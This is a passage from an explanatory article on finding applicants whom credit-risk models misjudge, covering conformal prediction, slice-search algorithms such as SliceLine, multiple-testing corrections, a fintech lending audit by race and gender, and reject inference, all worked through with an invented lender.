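With small samples, members of a rare group seldom make each other look familiar. For example, a random 256 of the invented lender's 60,000 loans would include fewer than one returning emigrant on average. However, each split uses only one field, so the method can need many splits to isolate an application that is unusual only in its combination of values.

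A lender whose underwriting model uses decision trees can also count the past loans each prediction is based on. A tree sorts applications into groups of similar applications, called leaves, and uses the default rate of the past loans in a leaf as its prediction for new applications there. If three of 20 loans in a leaf defaulted, the prediction is 15%, with a standard error of eight percentage points. With 2,000 loans and the same default rate, the standard error would be 0.8 points.

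A random forest averages the leaf rates of many trees, so the lender needs to combine the counts. Each past loan i has a weight wᵢ in the prediction. In every tree where the loan shares a leaf with the applicant, it contributes one divided by the size of that leaf, and wᵢ is the average contribution over all trees. The weights add up to 1, and the effective number of loans behind the prediction is:

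n_eff = 1 / Σ wᵢ²

If 500 loans share the weight equally, n_eff is 500. If one loan has nearly all of it, n_eff is close to 1.

The number of training cases in a leaf is less useful for boosted trees, which add up many small corrections from different leaves. In one of the boosted models tested in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026), every leaf had to contain at least 20 training cases, so the count could not fall below 20 however unfamiliar the application was.

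Although a low count is a good reason to doubt a prediction, a high count is only weak evidence that the prediction is reliable. A leaf for people with a long gap in credit activity may contain 500 loans, nearly all to borrowers who had trouble getting credit. Their repayment record gives a precise default rate, but that rate doesn't apply to returning emigrants.

### Disagreement among equally accurate models

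Developers can usually build several models that are about equally accurate overall but reach different decisions on some applications. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. To measure it, an analyst trains a range of models, keeps those nearly as accurate as the best one, and calculates for each applicant:

disagreement = (other models whose decision differs from the best model's) / (all other models kept)

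*Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (Cavus, 2026) measured disagreement between models on nine public datasets chosen as credit portfolios, although one records which customers of a Portuguese bank opened a deposit after a marketing call. Cavus used software to train up to 20 models on each dataset and kept those whose AUC was within 5% of the best. Disagreement was near zero when the models' average confidence was above 90%, and between 50% and 80% for cases close to the decision threshold. It averaged 14% among cases with the rarer outcome, usually default, and 6% among the rest.

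These figures don't apply directly to a lender. Cavus used a threshold of 50%, and the invented lender's is 10%, so different applicants would be near the cutoff. The 5% tolerance is also generous. On data about Taiwanese credit-card clients, the best AUC was 0.777, so a model with an AUC of 0.738 still qualified.

The extra computing need not be large. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports that a small set of models can give a good estimate if they differ in both training data and settings. Its experiments included employment data.

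Disagreement about decisions mainly identifies people near the cutoff. Suppose 20 models predict default rates of 9% to 11% for an ordinary applicant and 13% to 18% for a returning emigrant. The models disagree about whether to approve the ordinary applicant, but they all decline the emigrant. The lender could instead compare the spread of the predicted rates, which would at least show that the emigrant's prediction is less stable.

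Even so, models trained on the same records can all learn the same misleading connection between dormant files and default. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, warn that models may agree and still be wrong. Their measure combines how far the models' average prediction is from the decision threshold with how much each prediction changes when the input changes slightly. They tested it on language tasks and on language models adapted to classify tabular records. Checking a group of models instead of one left far fewer errors unreviewed but sent moderately more cases to people.

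### Conformal prediction and its average guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single predicted rate with a set of possible outcomes, and guarantees how often the sets will include the actual outcome. For a loan, the set may contain repayment, default, both or neither. Applied to the invented lender with a target of 90%, the standard procedure that Singh and colleagues describe has four steps:

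1. The analyst sets aside loans with known outcomes that developers did not use in training. Suppose there are 999, of which 50 defaulted.
2. Each loan gets an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. With a predicted default rate of 4%, a borrower who repaid scores 0.04 and one who defaulted scores 0.96.
3. The analyst sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up if necessary. Here it is the 900th, and its value is, say, 0.09.
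4. For a new applicant, the set includes each outcome that would have an error score of 0.09 or less.

On average, at least 90% of such sets will include the actual outcome. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) states the main condition, that the scores of old and new cases must be exchangeable. This holds if both are random draws from the same population. A lender's set-aside loans all went to people it approved, so the guarantee does not extend to applicants it would decline.

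Even among approved borrowers, the guarantee is only an average. Overall coverage can reach 90% even if 1% of them are covered only 40% of the time, as long as the other 99% are covered about 90.5% of the time.

In the four-step example, defaulters do much worse than that. They all had predicted default rates below 10%, so their error scores are above 0.90 and the threshold of 0.09 excludes default from their sets. The sets include the actual outcome for 900 of the 999 loans, but for none of the 50 that defaulted.

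The usual remedy, called Mondrian conformal prediction, sets a separate threshold for each outcome. Singh and colleagues compared this with a single threshold on 15 tabular datasets, using seven types of model and a coverage target of 90%. Separate thresholds raised average coverage of the rarer outcome from 30.5% to 92.2%. On records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card clients, they raised coverage of defaulters from 57.7% to 90.3%.

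However, the separate thresholds made the sets less decisive. Across all the datasets, the share of cases whose set did not contain exactly one outcome rose from 12.5% to 38.3%, and the researchers' procedure would send all of these cases to a person. The effect could be greater at the invented lender. Suppose its thresholds are 0.08 for repayment and 0.97 for default. Everyone with a predicted default rate between 3% and 8% gets a set containing both outcomes. Someone at 9% gets a set containing only default, even though about nine in ten such people repay. The sets are therefore a poor substitute for a lending decision.

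Separate thresholds can also protect groups of applicants, but the analyst must first name the groups. *KMM-CP* (2026) describes the method as working on a partition of the data defined in advance. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends it to groups that overlap or whose membership is only partly known. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups*, present a method that identifies subgroups from combinations of fields, so the analyst does not have to name them. A lender would still need repayment outcomes to set the thresholds.

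All these methods have trouble with small groups. With a 90% target, a group needs at least nine past cases, because with eight the threshold would be the ninth-lowest score, which doesn't exist. Even more than nine may not be enough. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of Alzheimer's disease predictions, one version with separate thresholds fell short of its target in 71% of high-risk subgroups. For one rare subgroup, its range was only a fifth as wide as the standard method's and missed the patients' actual results.

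Conformal prediction has two further limitations for finding hidden edge cases. First, in the basic version, the set depends only on the predicted default rate, so a returning emigrant at 15.5% gets the same set as anyone else at that rate. Second, ordinary applicants can get an empty set, which Singh and colleagues treat as a sign of an atypical case. In the single-threshold example, any applicant at 9.5% would get one. *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (2025) proposes a version that enlarges the sets where training data are sparse, which is closer to what the lender needs.

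A group can also have good coverage but poor calibration. The payment-holiday borrowers have predicted default rates of about 4%, so under the single threshold their prediction sets contain only repayment. Of the 600 borrowers, 540 repay, which gives the group exactly the 90% coverage the lender asked for. But the other 10% default, two and a half times the predicted rate.

### Tests on groups left out of training

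To test whether a score detects unfamiliar people, an analyst can remove a known group from the training data and then score its members. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, did this with models that predicted deaths in hospital from 588 fields in intensive-care records. The records covered 21,139 stays at a Boston hospital and 38,072 at hospitals across the United States. They left out one group at a time, such as patients with epilepsy or emergency admissions, and used AUC to measure whether the models were more uncertain about that group than about other patients.

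The uncertainty scores did about as well as guessing, or worse, for every group except newborns. Two methods that modelled the patient data directly also struggled, though less badly. In another test, the researchers multiplied a randomly chosen field by up to 10,000, and most models became more confident. They explain that a classifier divides possible inputs into open-ended regions, and its confidence can keep growing far beyond the data. A logistic regression in lending has the same weakness. If long gaps in credit activity raise the predicted default rate, an even longer gap raises it further, even if the lender has never had such a borrower.

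Emergency admissions were the most worrying group in the Boston data because the models barely detected them as unfamiliar and also predicted their deaths less accurately. The AUC for these patients was 0.71 to 0.74, compared with about 0.85 for the better models on all patients.

This work is old and did not cover isolation forests or nearest neighbours. Both remain competitive for tabular data, according to *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (2026), but their performance varies widely between datasets. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) reports results for twelve methods on ADBench, a collection of datasets with labelled anomalies. On one dataset, nearest neighbours and isolation forests both had an AUC of at least 0.99. On another, both had an AUC of 0.51, and none of the twelve methods exceeded 0.55. On a third, nearest neighbours reached 0.94 and the isolation forest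 0.75.

The recent experiments on credit data by Cavus and by Singh and colleagues measure disagreement and coverage. They do not test whether a novelty score detects a group of borrowers missing from the comparison data. A lender could test this itself by removing all serving soldiers from that data, scoring their applications and checking how many rank near the top for novelty. A good result would be encouraging but would not guarantee that the score also detects emigrants.

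### Choosing how many applications to flag

No lender has a list of its hidden edge cases, so it has to start from the number of files its staff can read when it sets a threshold for review. *PairAudit* (2026), which studies human review of uncertain classifications, formalises this as a budget of H cases. The system ranks every case by score, and reviewers see only the first H. If a lender had examples of the cases it wanted, it could instead plot how many of them each threshold would catch. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) does this with an isolation forest for security alerts. Flagging the most unusual 20% of alerts caught all the known malicious ones, and flagging 2.5% caught about 40%.

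Suppose the invented lender can handle 2,000 extra reviews a year, or 2% of its applications. It scores a recent year's applications and sets the threshold at the score that 2% of them exceed. With a fixed threshold, the workload varies, so a marketing campaign in a new region could produce hundreds of flags in a week. Reviewing the eight highest-scoring applications each working day would keep the workload steady, but applicants would have to wait until the day's ranking was complete.

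Flagged applicants may also wait longer for a decision, and some groups will probably be flagged more often than others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that past discrimination and under-representation in lending data can leave some applicants with noisier or less complete credit histories, which makes predictions about them more uncertain. The lender should check which groups its threshold delays most.

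### Unfamiliar is not the same as misjudged

Suppose the score flags 2,000 applications, including 700 of the 1,000 from returning emigrants. It flags those 700 because their files combine a long history with little recent use. The payment-holiday borrowers have ordinary incomes, several accounts and no recorded missed payments, so the score flags them no more often than anyone else.

| Group | Applications | Flagged | Share flagged |
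|---|---|---|---|
| Returning emigrants | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| Payment-holiday borrowers, approved | 600 | 8 | 1.3% |
| Everyone else | 98,400 | 1,292 | 1.3% |

The novelty score works well for finding the emigrants but doesn't help find the payment-holiday borrowers, whom the model also misjudges. The model may judge most of the other 1,292 flagged applicants correctly. For example, an applicant with 25 credit cards, all paid in full every month, is rare, but the model may correctly predict a low risk of default.

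*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated both mismatches with image classifiers. Its experiments simulated a perfect novelty detector, which flagged every image from outside the training distribution and no others. When the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object the classifier had never learned, the detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most experiments, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar kinds of image. The detector also flagged altered images that the classifier still labelled correctly. For example, one classifier labelled 80% of images correctly after a moderate change in brightness, down from 94%.

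Unfamiliarity measures how far an application is from past data on the fields chosen for comparison. It doesn't measure whether the model misjudges the application, which depends on how people in that situation actually repay. A better distance formula can't fix this, though different fields may help. If the lender added a field for balances that stayed unchanged for months without a missed payment, the payment-holiday borrowers might stand out, but someone would first need a reason to create that field.

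A novelty score can still be worth using when most flags are false alarms. Under the profit figures behind the lender's 10% cutoff, a loan of 100 to an applicant from a group with a 6% default rate earns 6 − 60 × 0.06 = 2.4 on average, so a loan of 5,000 earns 120. Suppose the model would decline 550 of the 700 flagged emigrants. If reviewers recognised and approved all 550, the lender would gain 66,000, or 33 for each of the 2,000 reviews. Reviewing would then pay for itself if each file cost less than 33 to read. That break-even cost would be lower if reviewers missed some emigrants or approved people who should have been declined.

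### Checking whether high scores go with wrong predictions

The lender can test its novelty score on past loans without waiting another year. It scores each loan using only data available before the loan was made, since otherwise the loan could count as its own nearest neighbour. It then compares predicted and actual defaults among high-scoring loans, and does the same for low-scoring loans with similar predicted default rates. Unfamiliar applicants may be riskier on average, so matching on predicted rates keeps the lender from mistaking correctly predicted risk for model error.

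Comparing predicted and actual defaults among the flagged applications can miss a real problem. Suppose the lender approved 900 of the 2,000 flagged applications, including 150 from emigrants. The model predicts 12 defaults among those 150, and nine occur. If it is about right on the other 750, with 42 defaults, the lender will see about 51 defaults where the model predicted 54. The standard deviation is about seven, so the lender can't distinguish a gap of three from chance.

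Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. If one group of high-scoring loans defaults less than predicted and another defaults more, the total may still match the prediction. The lender should therefore group the high-scoring loans by the fields that make them unusual before comparing defaults, although each group will contain fewer loans.

A large gap between predicted and actual defaults would be good evidence that unfamiliar applicants need more attention. A small gap would be much weaker evidence that they don't, because the 550 flagged emigrants whom the lender declined have no repayment outcomes.

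## Searching repayment records for groups the model misjudges

The payment-holiday borrowers' files look ordinary, but after twelve months each of their loans has an outcome. The lender can then compare predicted and actual defaults within each slice, a set of applications that meet the same conditions on recorded fields, such as "self-employed and under two years at address". Search programs check thousands of slices automatically, so nobody has to suspect a group beforehand. They can't assess declined applicants, who have no loan outcomes.

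The search should use loans that were not in the model's training data. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) explains that a deep-learning model can fit its training data almost perfectly, so its mistakes on that data are little guide to how it handles new cases.

### How SliceLine searches

*SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) presents a search algorithm of the same name. Each loan has an error of zero or more, such as the squared difference between the predicted default rate and the outcome, which is 1 for default and 0 for repayment. Numerical fields become bands, so that a condition might be "income in the second-lowest band". The program gives each slice a score:

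score = α × (average error in slice / average error overall − 1) − (1 − α) × (n / s − 1)

Here n is the number of loans, s is the number in the slice and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The first part raises the score of slices with large errors, and the second lowers the score of small slices. A slice must contain at least 32 loans or 1% of the data, whichever is larger. For the invented lender's 60,000 approved loans, the minimum is 600 loans.

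The program looks for the K slices with the highest positive scores, in this order:

1. It scores every slice with one condition and drops those that are too small.
2. It combines the remaining slices in pairs to form slices with two conditions.
3. Before counting any loans, it calculates the best score each new slice could have. Adding a condition can only remove loans, so the new slice can't have more loans, or more total error, than either of the slices it came from.
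4. It skips the new slice if it must be too small, or if its best possible score is not above both zero and the K-th best score so far. Any narrower slice inside it would fail for the same reason, so the program skips those too.
5. It scores the slices that remain, then moves on to three conditions, and so on.

Suppose the lender records the longest run of months in which each account's balance stayed the same. The highest band contains 1,800 borrowers, including all 600 payment-holiday borrowers. The model correctly predicts an 8% default rate for the other 1,200, who have missed payments on record. The squared errors of the 1,800 loans total about 144, or 0.08 per loan, compared with an average of 0.047 across all the lender's loans.

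The program now considers adding the condition "no missed payments", which would leave exactly the payment-holiday borrowers. With α at 0.95, the value in most of Sagadeeva and Boehm's experiments, no slice of 600 to 1,800 loans with a total error of 144 or less can score above −0.9. The program therefore skips the very slice the lender needs. That slice has twice the average error, which adds 0.95 to its score, but the size penalty is 0.05 × 99, or 4.95. Its score would be positive only if α were above 0.99. (At 0.5, the starting value in the published algorithm, no slice can ever have a positive score, because it would need to contain more than all the error in the data.)

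Skipping makes very large searches practical. In a 192-million-row dataset from the advertising company Criteo, only 209 of about 76 million single conditions met the minimum size, and the program searched combinations of up to six conditions in under 45 minutes on a cluster of computers. Kotsampougioukoglou and Tsoumakos independently repeated the study and report results that agree with the original.

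### Why lending needs a calibration measure

Raising α to 0.995 gives the payment-holiday slice a score of about 0.5. But a slice of 6,000 loans that defaulted at 9%, exactly the rate the model predicted, would score about 0.7 and rank higher. The error measure causes this problem, as a comparison of four slices of approved loans shows. For simplicity, the comparison assumes that all loans in a slice have the same predicted default rate.

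| Slice | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Share wrongly classified | Average squared error | Actual minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk, correctly predicted | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.048 | 0 |
| High risk, correctly predicted | 9% | 9% | 9% | 0.082 | 0 |
| Payment-holiday borrowers | 4% | 10% | 10% | 0.094 | +6 points |
| Returning emigrants, approved | 8% | 6% | 6% | 0.057 | −2 points |

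The lender in effect classified these people as repayers by approving them, so its error rate for them is their default rate. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) uses SliceLine with this kind of error, counting each image's classification as right or wrong. That makes sense for images, which have a correct label, but a single default doesn't show that a predicted 4% chance of default was wrong.

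Squared error has much the same weakness. If the true default rate is p and the prediction is q, the average squared error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². For the payment-holiday borrowers this is 0.09 + 0.0036, and only the second term, about 4% of the total, comes from the model's mistake.

*How Divergent Is Your Data?* (Pastor, Gavgavian and colleagues, 2021) describes DivExplorer, another search program, which looks for slices with unusually high rates of false positives or false negatives. Neither rate helps with approved loans at the lender's own cutoff, because the model classified every approved borrower as a repayer. The false-negative rate is therefore 100% in any slice with a default.

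A different cutoff would not solve the problem. In *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026), a model classified 22,091 Lending Club loans from 2018 as defaults because their predicted default rates were at least 23%. About 74% of those borrowers repaid. This does not indicate a fault, because three in four borrowers with a predicted default rate of 25% are expected to repay.

*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) searches for slices where the model ranks borrowers badly. The simplest score for a slice is the overall AUC minus the AUC within the slice. This could find groups such as people with thin credit files. But AUC doesn't reflect calibration errors, within a slice or across a portfolio. Recalibrating Tiwari's model cut the average gap between predicted and actual default rates from 28.6 to 5.9 percentage points without changing the order of the borrowers.

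Lenders use predicted default rates to set prices and cutoffs, so calibration error within a slice usually matters most. A suitable score is the gap between actual and predicted defaults, in standard deviations:

z = (D − Σpᵢ) / √(Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

D is the number of defaults in the slice, and pᵢ is the predicted probability that loan i defaults. The payment-holiday borrowers score 7.5, and the two slices the model predicted correctly score zero. The sign shows whether the model understates or overstates risk.

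SliceLine can't use this score directly, because it requires errors of zero or more. A developer could keep its step-by-step search and replace the rule for skipping slices. For example, a search for slices with at least 25 excess defaults could skip everything inside a slice with only 20 defaults, because a narrower slice can't have more excess defaults than the wider slice has defaults.

### Exhaustive and approximate searches

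DivExplorer finds every combination of conditions that covers enough records and compares the model's behaviour in each with its behaviour overall. It also estimates how much each condition adds to the difference, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total fairly among contributors (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, *Looking for Trouble*, 2021). For the payment-holiday slice, these estimates could show whether the unchanged balances alone explain the excess defaults or whether the clean payment record matters too.

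Exhaustive searches take a lot of computation when there are many fields. With 100 fields of two values each, there are over 1.3 million slices with up to three conditions. *Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025) reduces the work by choosing a random sample of records and considering only slices that contain at least one of them. It keeps the 50 best slices at each step and adds conditions to those. On 200,000 reviews with 2,000 features, it was up to a hundred times faster than an exhaustive search, and a method based on DivExplorer ran out of memory.

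Divisi also has a ranking function that compares a slice's average for any numerical outcome with the overall average, so the lender can supply each loan's outcome minus its predicted default rate.

Because the program samples records, it can miss small groups. By default it samples 100 records, and the chance that none of them comes from a group making up 1% of the loans is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Sampling 100 defaulters instead, 2% of whom are payment-holiday borrowers, reduces the chance to 13%. Sampling 500 loans of any kind reduces it to less than 1%. For a lender with 60,000 loans, the larger sample or an exhaustive search is probably practical.

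### How many alarms are false

Suppose the lender has fifty fields, each divided into five bands. That makes 250 slices with one condition. There are 1,225 pairs of fields, each with 25 combinations of bands, which makes 30,625 slices with two conditions. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated on every slice, testing all 30,875 at the usual 5% level would flag about 1,540 by chance.

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), which describes an earlier program, Slice Finder, warns of this problem. Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that false discoveries are unlikely with SliceLine because it returns a short list of fairly large slices, which people then inspect using statistical tests. The tests are essential because size and a short list alone offer little protection. If the bands are equal in size and the fields are unrelated, a slice with two conditions contains 2,400 loans. For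 that slice, a predicted default rate of 5% implies 120 defaults, with a standard deviation of about 11. Among 30,000 such slices, the most extreme would typically be about four standard deviations off by chance, with perhaps 163 defaults. It would appear at the top of the list with a default rate of 6.8% instead of 5%, and a reviewer could easily think of a plausible reason for the difference.

*SubROC* shows that an unfiltered list of slices can be misleading. On a dataset of 30,000 credit records, the plain AUC search returned five slices averaging only 24 records each. Their AUC averaged 0.75 below the overall figure, yet none passed a significance test on separate data. The full method favours larger slices and those with a better balance of defaulters and repayers. Of the 100 slices it found, 38 passed the test, and the five it finally returned averaged about 1,500 records.

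The simplest protection is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 30,875 tests, a slice needs a gap of about 4.8 standard deviations. The payment-holiday borrowers, at 7.5, pass easily. They also pass an exact calculation, which is stricter because the bell curve understates how often high counts occur when so few defaults are expected. It requires 51 defaults from the 600 loans instead of 48, and this group has 60. The approved emigrants are only about one standard deviation off and would need about 21 years of loans to reach 4.8.

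The payment-holiday borrowers pass the threshold of 4.8 standard deviations only if recorded fields separate them well enough from other borrowers. Suppose the slice also includes borrowers for whom a 4% prediction is correct. The excess stays at 36 defaults, but the standard deviation grows with every loan added. Once the slice contains more than about 1,460 loans, the excess is less than 4.8 standard deviations. The payment-holiday borrowers therefore have to make up at least two fifths of the slice.

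Adding all 2.45 million slices with three conditions to the search would raise the threshold only from 4.8 to 5.6 standard deviations. The bigger obstacle is that those slices would contain only 480 loans on average.

The lender should base its minimum slice size on the smallest error it wants to find. Suppose the model predicts a 4% default rate for a group whose true rate is 10%. The group needs about 350 loans for its expected excess of defaults to be significant under an exact test with the correction for 30,875 slices. If the true rate is 6%, it needs about 2,600. SliceLine's 1% rule would exclude a group of 400 loans with a true rate of 10%, even though the test could have confirmed the error.

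Siegl and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged slices instead of the chance of any false alarm at all. It works even when slices overlap. For each slice, the analyst calculates a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the model were right, and sorts the m slices from the smallest p-value to the largest. The analyst then finds the last position k at which the p-value is no more than:

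0.05 × k / (m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m))

Every slice up to that position passes. With 30,875 slices, the sum in brackets is about 10.9, so the method is more lenient than Bonferroni only if at least eleven slices pass. It is most useful when the model has many errors, or when one error appears in many overlapping slices.

### Confirming a slice on later loans

Divisi and SubROC both search one part of the data for slices and evaluate those slices on another part. Neither splits the data by time, but a lender learns more by evaluating the slices on later loans, which also show whether the error has lasted. For example, it could search for slices in the loans it made in 2023 and test them on loans from 2024.

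Suppose the lender carries 20 slices forward. It has only 20 tests to correct for and knows which direction to expect for each gap, so a gap of 2.8 standard deviations is enough. If nothing has changed, the payment-holiday borrowers should again be about 7.5 standard deviations off. The slice that had 163 defaults by chance would probably fall back to about 120. Even a real gap usually shrinks, because slices get onto the list partly through luck. The lender should therefore use the second year's figures to estimate the size of an error before changing the model or its referral rules.

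A slice from the list that staff wrote before launch needs even less evidence. If the lender tests only one suspicion, about two standard deviations is enough. The emigrants would reach that threshold in under four years, compared with 21 years if the lender relied on the search of 30,875 slices.

### When no recorded field marks the group

If the lender stored only current balances and missed payments, the payment-holiday borrowers would be spread across slices with thousands of other people. A typical slice of 2,400 loans would contain 24 of them and have one or two excess defaults, far too few to notice. To find them, the lender would have to return to the original credit files and create new fields, such as how long a balance stayed unchanged.

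Text can also supply new fields. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, which uses a language model to label records by a criterion the user writes. A lender could use it to label whether each underwriter's note mentions a payment holiday, then include that label as another field in the search. However, someone must first think of the criterion, and the lender should check a sample of the labels by hand.

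Yu and colleagues propose a method that needs no such criterion. It links each case to its nearest neighbours, then selects a limited share of the cases that have large errors and many links to one another. On a benchmark with known weak groups, 47% to 61% of the ten cases it ranked highest belonged to the right group, depending on the type of weakness. For the best of three older methods, the figure was 36% to 53%. The researchers also tested their method on medical images, driving scenes and online comments.

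Loans are harder, because even a correctly predicted group includes some defaulters with large individual errors. The model predicted 24 defaults among the payment-holiday borrowers, and 60 occurred. A dense cluster of defaulters may be a risky group that the lender has already priced for, so the lender still needs to compare each cluster's predicted and actual default rates. The method also works only if a group's members share something the data record, because otherwise no algorithm can separate them from everyone else.

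### An audit of a fintech lender

Race is an important example of a characteristic missing from loan records, since US law bars lenders from collecting it for loans other than mortgages. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), Coots, Bartlett and colleagues audited a large American platform that approves and prices unsecured personal loans without human intervention. Their main data covered 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, including monthly repayments and every variable in the platform's risk model. The platform used a standard method to estimate the probability that each borrower belonged to each racial group from their surname and location, and it estimated gender from first names.

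The platform withheld its own risk score, so the researchers reconstructed the model. They trained XGBoost on the same variables, without race or gender, and predicted each loan's risk using a version trained on other loans. The reconstructed model had an AUC of 0.665. They compared predicted and actual default rates by group. They also calculated the annualised internal rate of return, the yearly discount rate at which the repayments are worth exactly the amount lent.

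| Group | Borrowers (estimated) | Default rate | Annual return | Reconstructed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 38,070 | 10.7% | 8.3–8.8% | Well calibrated |
| Black | 8,234 | 13.4% | 7.7% | Understates risk |
| Hispanic | 14,982 | 12.4% | 8.3–8.8% | Well calibrated |
| Asian | 4,795 | 10.6% | 8.3–8.8% | Well calibrated |
| Women | 31,383 | 10.5% | 9.1% | Slightly overstates risk |
| Men | 34,375 | 11.8% | 8.3% | Well calibrated |

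Hispanic borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, but the model predicted both groups' rates well, so a search for high default rates alone would have flagged Hispanic borrowers even though the model hadn't misjudged them. The researchers also trained a second model that included race and gender. It was well calibrated for every group, but its AUC was only 0.667, so close to the first model's that a lender watching AUC would probably ignore the difference.

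Because the reconstructed model might differ from the real one, the researchers also looked at interest rates, which should rise with the platform's own estimate of risk. At any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men. This suggests that the platform's model made errors similar to the reconstructed model's. Relative to their actual risk, Black borrowers therefore paid less for loans than white borrowers, and women paid more than men.

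Coots and colleagues considered two other explanations for the differences in profit. One was that the platform deliberately accepted lower returns from some groups, but its target returns for Black borrowers and men were among the highest. The other was that those borrowers were better at shopping around, but similar gaps remained when the researchers estimated what returns would have been if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer. That estimate is less certain because it applies results from people who took loans to people who didn't.

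By one estimate, using the second model would reduce approval rates by about 3 percentage points for Black applicants and half a point for men, and raise them by 1.5 points for women. Lenders can't legally adopt it, because US fair-lending law prohibits using race or gender in lending decisions.

The researchers caution that a model can be miscalibrated even if its developers weren't negligent, because the variables that lenders may legally use might not capture everything relevant to default. For example, people with the same income may differ in whether relatives could help them through a bad month. The researchers present this as only one possible explanation and say they can't identify the exact cause from the data.

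Because the audit tested large groups chosen in advance, it could detect fairly small errors. With the six groups in the table, a Bonferroni correction requires an error of about 2.6 standard deviations, or roughly one percentage point for the Black borrowers. But the audit covered only funded loans, and its profit test can't detect unfair refusals. A lender that turned away minority applicants at random and priced the remaining loans fairly would pass the test.

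A model can also be well calibrated for a large group but misjudge a smaller group within it. Suppose half of the invented lender's 60,000 borrowers are women, and the payment-holiday borrowers are evenly split between men and women. Each gender would have 18 more defaults than the expected 1,500 or so, with a standard deviation of 38, so an audit by gender would find nothing wrong. Tiwari's subgroup checks on employment length, home ownership, loan term and income verification would probably also miss these borrowers, since none of them shows whether an earlier lender left a paused payment off the record.

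## Learning how declined applicants would have repaid

An audit of funded loans leaves out everyone the lender refused, including the 800 returning emigrants whom the invented lender declines each year. Without loans, they have no repayment records that could correct the model's prediction that 15.5% would default, so the lender keeps declining people like them, although only 6% would default.

To break this cycle, the lender can estimate the missing outcomes, set limits on how bad they could plausibly be, look for them in other lenders' records, or make some of the loans and see whether the borrowers repay.

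### Why a wrong decline lasts

The default rate of all returning emigrants is a weighted average of two rates:

overall rate = share approved × rate among approved + share declined × rate among declined

The lender approves 20% of emigrants, and 6% of those default. The default rate among the other 80%, had they been approved, could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate could be anything from 1.2% to 81.2%. Ten more years of ordinary lending would add 2,000 approved emigrants and make the 6% estimate very precise, but the range for the overall rate would still be 80 percentage points wide.

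How well approved applicants represent declined ones depends on how the lender made its decisions. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes decisions based only on recorded fields from those that also used unrecorded information. In the first case, approved and declined applicants with identical fields should default at the same rate. But a strict cutoff leaves no such pairs, so a model has to extrapolate, for example from emigrants with a three-year gap in their credit activity to those with a ten-year gap.

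If staff also used facts outside the recorded fields, approved and declined applicants with identical fields can still differ in how likely they are to repay. Suppose an underwriter approves immigrants who bring a reference from a foreign bank. Their repayment is a poor guide to how immigrants without one would have repaid. A lender can rarely tell how much this matters, because nobody recorded those facts.

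### Reject inference

Reject inference assigns estimated outcomes to declined applicants so that developers can train a model on them too. The crudest version treats every declined applicant as a defaulter. Parcelling sorts them into bands by predicted risk and labels a share of each band as defaulters, usually a larger share than actually defaulted among approved borrowers in the same band. Reweighting gives more weight in training to the approved borrowers who look most like the declined applicants, without assigning outcomes to the declined applicants themselves.

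Most studies test these methods only on approved borrowers, so they cannot show whether the methods work for anyone else. Kozodoi and colleagues had a better test because Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applicants at random. Of these, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of the 39,579 borrowers Monedo had approved in the usual way. Monedo had usually approved 20% to 40% of applicants, so if the two samples are comparable, between 73% and 84% of those it declined would have fallen that far behind.

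The researchers trained models with each method and tested them on the random sample. The table's last column gives the default rate among the applicants each model rated safest, averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%.

| Training method | AUC | Default rate among the safest |
|---|---|---|
| Approved loans only | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| All declined applicants labelled as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
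| Declined applicants labelled by bureau score | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Labelling every declined applicant as a defaulter did the most damage, even though most of them probably would have defaulted. The best method, bias-aware self-learning, is the researchers' own. It labels only some of the declined applicants:

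1. An isolation forest trained on approved applicants scores how unfamiliar each declined applicant is. The program discards those least like approved applicants, for whom predictions are unreliable, and those most like them, who would add little information.
2. A logistic regression trained on approved loans scores a random sample of the rest. The program labels the applicants with the lowest predicted risk as repayers and those with the highest as defaulters, and leaves the others unlabelled. It adds more defaulters than repayers, because declined applicants are riskier on average.
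3. The program adds these cases to the training data and fits a stronger model, using XGBoost.
4. It repeats the labelling and training until the stronger model stops improving.

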